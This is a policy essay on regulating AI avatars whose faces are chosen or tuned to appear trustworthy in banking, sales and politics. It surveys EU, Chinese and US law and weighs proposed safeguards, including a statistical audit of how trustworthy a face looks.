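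The same amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave suppliers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Software can detect these marks, but a customer looking at an avatar may not see them. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, so researchers could vary an avatar's face without telling participants that it was an AI, as long as they followed the usual ethical rules. A bank that tests two faces on its customers is not exempt, but Article 50 requires it to disclose only that the agent is an AI, not that the bank is comparing faces.

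### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI altogether, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has applied since February 2025. One of the bans covers manipulation, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions that must all hold:

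1. A company markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

An invented face could meet all four, since none of them requires a copy of a real person. It is debatable whether choosing a trustworthy face counts as a manipulative technique. Customers can see the face, so it is not subliminal in the way a briefly flashed image is. Blending a customer's own features into the face is closer to subliminal, because participants in experiments did not notice the blending.

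The Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or other weaknesses, and that an AI system can learn them without anyone intending it. An operator could therefore break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, if its software automatically keeps whichever face sells the most products.

The conditions on distortion and harm are harder to meet. The Commission excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion, and a face that raises the share of people who accept an offer from 20% to 21% would probably count as minor. An authority would also have to show a plausible causal link between the face and the decision. No published experiment seems to have isolated that link in conversations with an AI agent.

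Small harms to many customers may not count either. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but also says the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. Suppose a face leads 10,000 customers to invest €10,000 each in a fund that charges 1 percentage point a year more than an equally good one. They lose about €1 million in total in the first year, but only about €100 each.

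After 20 years, however, each would be about €4,600 worse off if the cheaper fund grew by 5% a year and the more expensive one by 4%. The Commission treats long-lasting and cumulative effects as reasons to consider harm significant. An authority could therefore find the effect on a pension seriously harmful even if it saw little harm in the first year's losses.

An operator may still break the ban even if it discloses that its avatar is an AI. The European Commission says deceptive techniques may sometimes distort behaviour despite a notice, but it also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. In practice, the ban is more likely to apply to a fraudster whose avatar impersonates a customer's relative than to a bank that gives its avatar a kind face. The two bans that the Digital Omnibus added do not concern persuasion. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material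 or intimate images without consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

EU consumer law may be more useful against small individual losses, because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers unfair practices likely to lead an average consumer to make a buying decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission notes that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the court also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

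An authority could argue that a company exploits people's bias toward trustworthy-looking faces when it gives its AI agent the face that sells the most. The authority would still have to explain why this is unfair when hiring a personable salesperson is not.

### China and the United States

Both China and the United States have stricter rules for copying a real person's face than for inventing one. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that forbid people to create or distribute recognisable digital replicas of others without consent (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026). "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception," said Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office. The rule on replicas does not cover invented faces, although his argument applies equally well to them.

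A growing number of US states have laws against AI impersonation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026). Older rights of publicity also protect people against the unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. A company can largely avoid these laws by inventing a face that does not resemble anyone recognisable, so the laws give operators a reason to use generated faces.

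The laws in the table do cover invented faces. The years are those in which they took effect.

| Law | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules (2023) and labelling measures (2025) | AI-generated content, including faces | Labels on generated content |
| California's bot law (2019) | Bots that try to sell something or influence a vote | No deception about being a bot; disclosure protects the operator |
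| California's companion chatbot law (2026) | Chatbots that can sustain a social relationship | Notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human |
| New York's synthetic performer law (2026) | Advertisements | Conspicuous disclosure of AI-generated performers |

New York's law addresses invented faces most directly, because it defines a synthetic performer as one that viewers would not recognise as any real performer. But it was written for advertisements, and it is less clear whether a live conversation with a bank's avatar counts as one. California's companion chatbot law excludes bots used only for customer service. None of these laws restricts how trustworthy the face may look.

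In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft required providers to tell users they were dealing with an AI, and barred providers from inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". This ban could apply to an avatar that uses affection to sell. But a bank's AI adviser that mainly explains funds might not count as an emotional service, and the draft set no standard for avatars' faces.

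### Rosenberg's proposals

Rosenberg wants rules for what he calls virtual spokespersons, simulated characters that promote something in conversation. He argues that regulators should, at a minimum, consider requiring these characters to look distinct from human representatives, say when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. He fears that the methods used for AI upselling could also spread propaganda and disinformation, though he does not regard upselling itself as a threat to society.

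Naming the sponsor would add the most information when the sponsor is not the company whose app the customer is using. If a fund manager pays a bank to recommend its products, the customer needs to know about the fund manager as well as the bank. Agents that follow the Commission's guidance to disclose whom they act for may still not reveal such a payment.

An announcement of promotional content would come during the conversation, when warnings have worked better than general labels. But operators would have to decide when a conversation becomes promotional. An avatar that explains how inflation erodes savings may be giving useful information, preparing the customer to buy a fund, or both. A simple rule would require the announcement before the agent names any product its operator profits from. In a bank's app, the announcement might then precede nearly every answer, and customers would soon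 ignore it.

Rosenberg developed the idea of giving virtual content a distinct appearance for augmented reality, in which glasses or a headset could place a simulated shop assistant among real ones. He suggests, for example, that virtual products could glow or shimmer. Requiring a distinct appearance would be less useful in a banking app that already presents its adviser as an AI, and it would do little to make an avatar less appealing. Rosenberg expects AI assistants in augmented reality to appear as "cute creatures that earn our trust", which nobody would confuse with human advisers.

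### Design rules and what they would cost

Requiring AI agents to have visibly artificial faces might slightly reduce people's initial trust in them, since people have tended to trust stylised avatars a little less than realistic ones. The main objection is that a cartoon face can look trustworthy too. The rule would also make people trust a hospital's avatar slightly less, just as it would a bank's. That may be acceptable, because a cartoon doctor persuaded people about as well as a real actor did. But if the face makes so little difference, the rule would not protect bank customers much either.

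A rule requiring an AI agent to show every user the same face would stop operators from adapting the face to each person. It would also let customers learn from the agent's record and leave inspectors with only one face to check. But the operator could still choose the most trustworthy-looking face from many candidates.

A single face also doesn't suit everyone. Students trusted a virtual tutor more when it looked and sounded like a professor they knew, and some patients may find it easier to discuss a medical problem with an avatar of their own sex. Operators could keep much of the benefit of different faces by offering everyone the same small set and letting each user choose. Users might still pick a face that makes them more likely to buy, but the operator could not secretly assign it to them.

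The rule most directly aimed at manipulation would forbid operators from choosing faces by their effect on sales or votes. It would stop the tests operators use to learn which impressions influence what people buy or how they vote. Because the rule would cover only sales and votes, a health service could still test which avatar helps patients take their medicine correctly, and a school could test which one helps pupils learn.

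Enforcement would be difficult because operators could optimise for something closely related to sales. A bank could choose the face with the highest trust ratings, or the one that keeps customers talking longest. It could also buy an avatar from a supplier that had already done the testing. Inspectors would have to examine both companies' records, including which faces they rejected and why. A broader ban on testing faces would close these gaps, but it would also stop operators from finding out that an avatar confuses older customers or puts off a minority group.

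Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents adjust their tactics to persuade a user. He would also limit the tracking of emotional data. A narrower rule would let an agent respond to emotions but not use them to steer a purchase or a vote. This would keep the agent from switching to another argument mid-conversation when it detects that one has failed.

The difficulty is that an agent can use the same reaction to help a person or to sell to them. A tutor that notices confusion can explain a problem again, and a virtual nurse that notices fear can slow down. If a bank's avatar reassures a client who is alarmed by a loss, it may prevent a panicked sale, but it may also keep money in a fund that earns the bank high fees. One possible compromise would let the agent respond to a reaction by simplifying its explanation, offering a break or calling a human,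 but not by changing which product it recommends or how hard it pushes it.

The AI Act already bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover an agent that infers frustration from a pupil's typed answers, because the words are not biometric data. A rule against emotional persuasion would have the same gap unless it covered words as well as faces and voices.

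A text-only option lets people avoid the face, and Citi Sky already has one. It puts little burden on honest operators, but it helps only people who think to use it, and those most influenced by a face may also be those who most like seeing it. Making text the default would protect more people, but it would make the agent harder to use for people who read with difficulty or have poor eyesight.

Text can persuade too, so operators should give people who choose the text option the same information and prices as those who see a face, without a harder sales pitch.

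A mandatory pause before large decisions would give customers time to compare fees or ask a relative, and the interface could hide the avatar and show the terms in writing. But a one-day pause may be too short for the agent's influence to fade on its own, which took months in experiments with text.

A required pause can also do harm. Someone who has finally agreed to book a cancer screening may lose their nerve, and a customer moving money away from a fraudster cannot wait until tomorrow. The rule should exempt medical appointments, cancellations and emergency transfers. Lawmakers would also have to stop operators from splitting one large sale into several small ones. If the pause applied above €10,000, an avatar could recommend a €6,000 purchase today and another next week.

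### An audit of how trustworthy an avatar looks

A regulator could also limit how trustworthy an avatar's face looks, using ratings of real people as the comparison. An auditor would collect short, silent clips of the avatar and of human advisers, and a panel would rate the trustworthiness of each from 1 to 7. The avatar's clips should come from the live service, because an operator could otherwise submit a neutral version and show customers a warmer one.

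The same people should rate the avatar and the reference faces in one session, because average ratings can shift from one study to the next.

The number of raters depends on how much they disagree and how precise the result must be. For a 95% confidence interval, the formula is:

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

Here s is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and m is the margin of error on either side of the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a margin of 0.3, n = (1.96 × 1.2 / 0.3)², or about 62 raters.

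Suppose the human advisers average 4.2, their individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the regulator sets the limit at the 90th percentile. If the averages follow a bell curve, the limit is 4.2 + 1.28 × 0.5, or 4.84. An avatar that scores 5.3 exceeds the limit because its whole interval, from 5.0 to 5.6, is above 4.84. One that scores 5.0 has an interval from 4.7 to 5.3, so the audit cannot show whether it exceeds the limit. Reducing the margin of error from 0.3 to 0.1 points would take 554 raters. These calculations assume the reference score is exact, so a real audit would need somewhat more raters or a large set of reference faces.

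This audit would detect the strongest kind of selection. Even if generated faces looked no more trustworthy on average than the human advisers, the most trustworthy-looking of 100 would score 5.4, about 1.2 points above the advisers' average.

However, operators could design their avatars to fall just below the limit, so every bank could have an avatar that looked more trustworthy than almost nine out of ten human advisers. A limit at the human average would prevent this, but it would exclude accurate likenesses of about half the advisers. OCBC modelled its avatars on staff, and it would be strange to forbid an employee's likeness because she looks trustworthy.

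### Who sets the limit and who rates the faces

Statistics can show how trustworthy an avatar looks compared with human faces, but someone has to decide how high a rank is acceptable. Operators and companies that sell avatars would prefer a generous limit. A financial regulator has more reason to protect customers, though it would need outside experts to run the ratings. For political avatars, an independent electoral commission would be a better choice than a government-appointed body, which would be deciding how honest an opposition candidate's agent may look. The commission would have to apply the same limit to every party.

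Any limit on how trustworthy an agent's face may look would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how much an extra 0.3 points of rated trustworthiness changes what customers do after a conversation. A cautious regulator could begin by collecting ratings and comparing them with sales and complaints. Publishing the ratings immediately might backfire, since a bank could advertise that it had the most trusted face in the industry.

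The choice of reference faces matters as much as the percentile. Banks probably choose advisers for website photos partly by appearance, and good lighting flatters them further, so comparing avatars with these photos would raise the limit. Using ordinary video calls with randomly chosen advisers, if they consented, would set a lower and fairer limit.

Raters' racial preferences could also make the audit protect some customers better than others. Suppose that four-fifths of the raters are white and one-fifth are Black, and that two avatars, one white and one Black, each score 4.95 among raters of their own race and 4.65 among the others. The white avatar would average 4.89 and exceed the limit of 4.84, while the Black avatar would average 4.71 and pass. Black customers could therefore meet an avatar that would exceed the limit based on Black raters' scores alone.

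Requiring the avatar to pass separately with each group of raters would solve this problem. Four groups of 62 would mean 248 raters, which a bank could easily afford. Separate tests would not help if raters of every race shared a prejudice against Black faces. They would rate a Black avatar lower than a white one with equally friendly features, so the Black avatar could be made to look friendlier before it reached the limit. The auditor could compare each avatar only with real people of the same race, but would then have to assign a race to a face that belongs to no real person.
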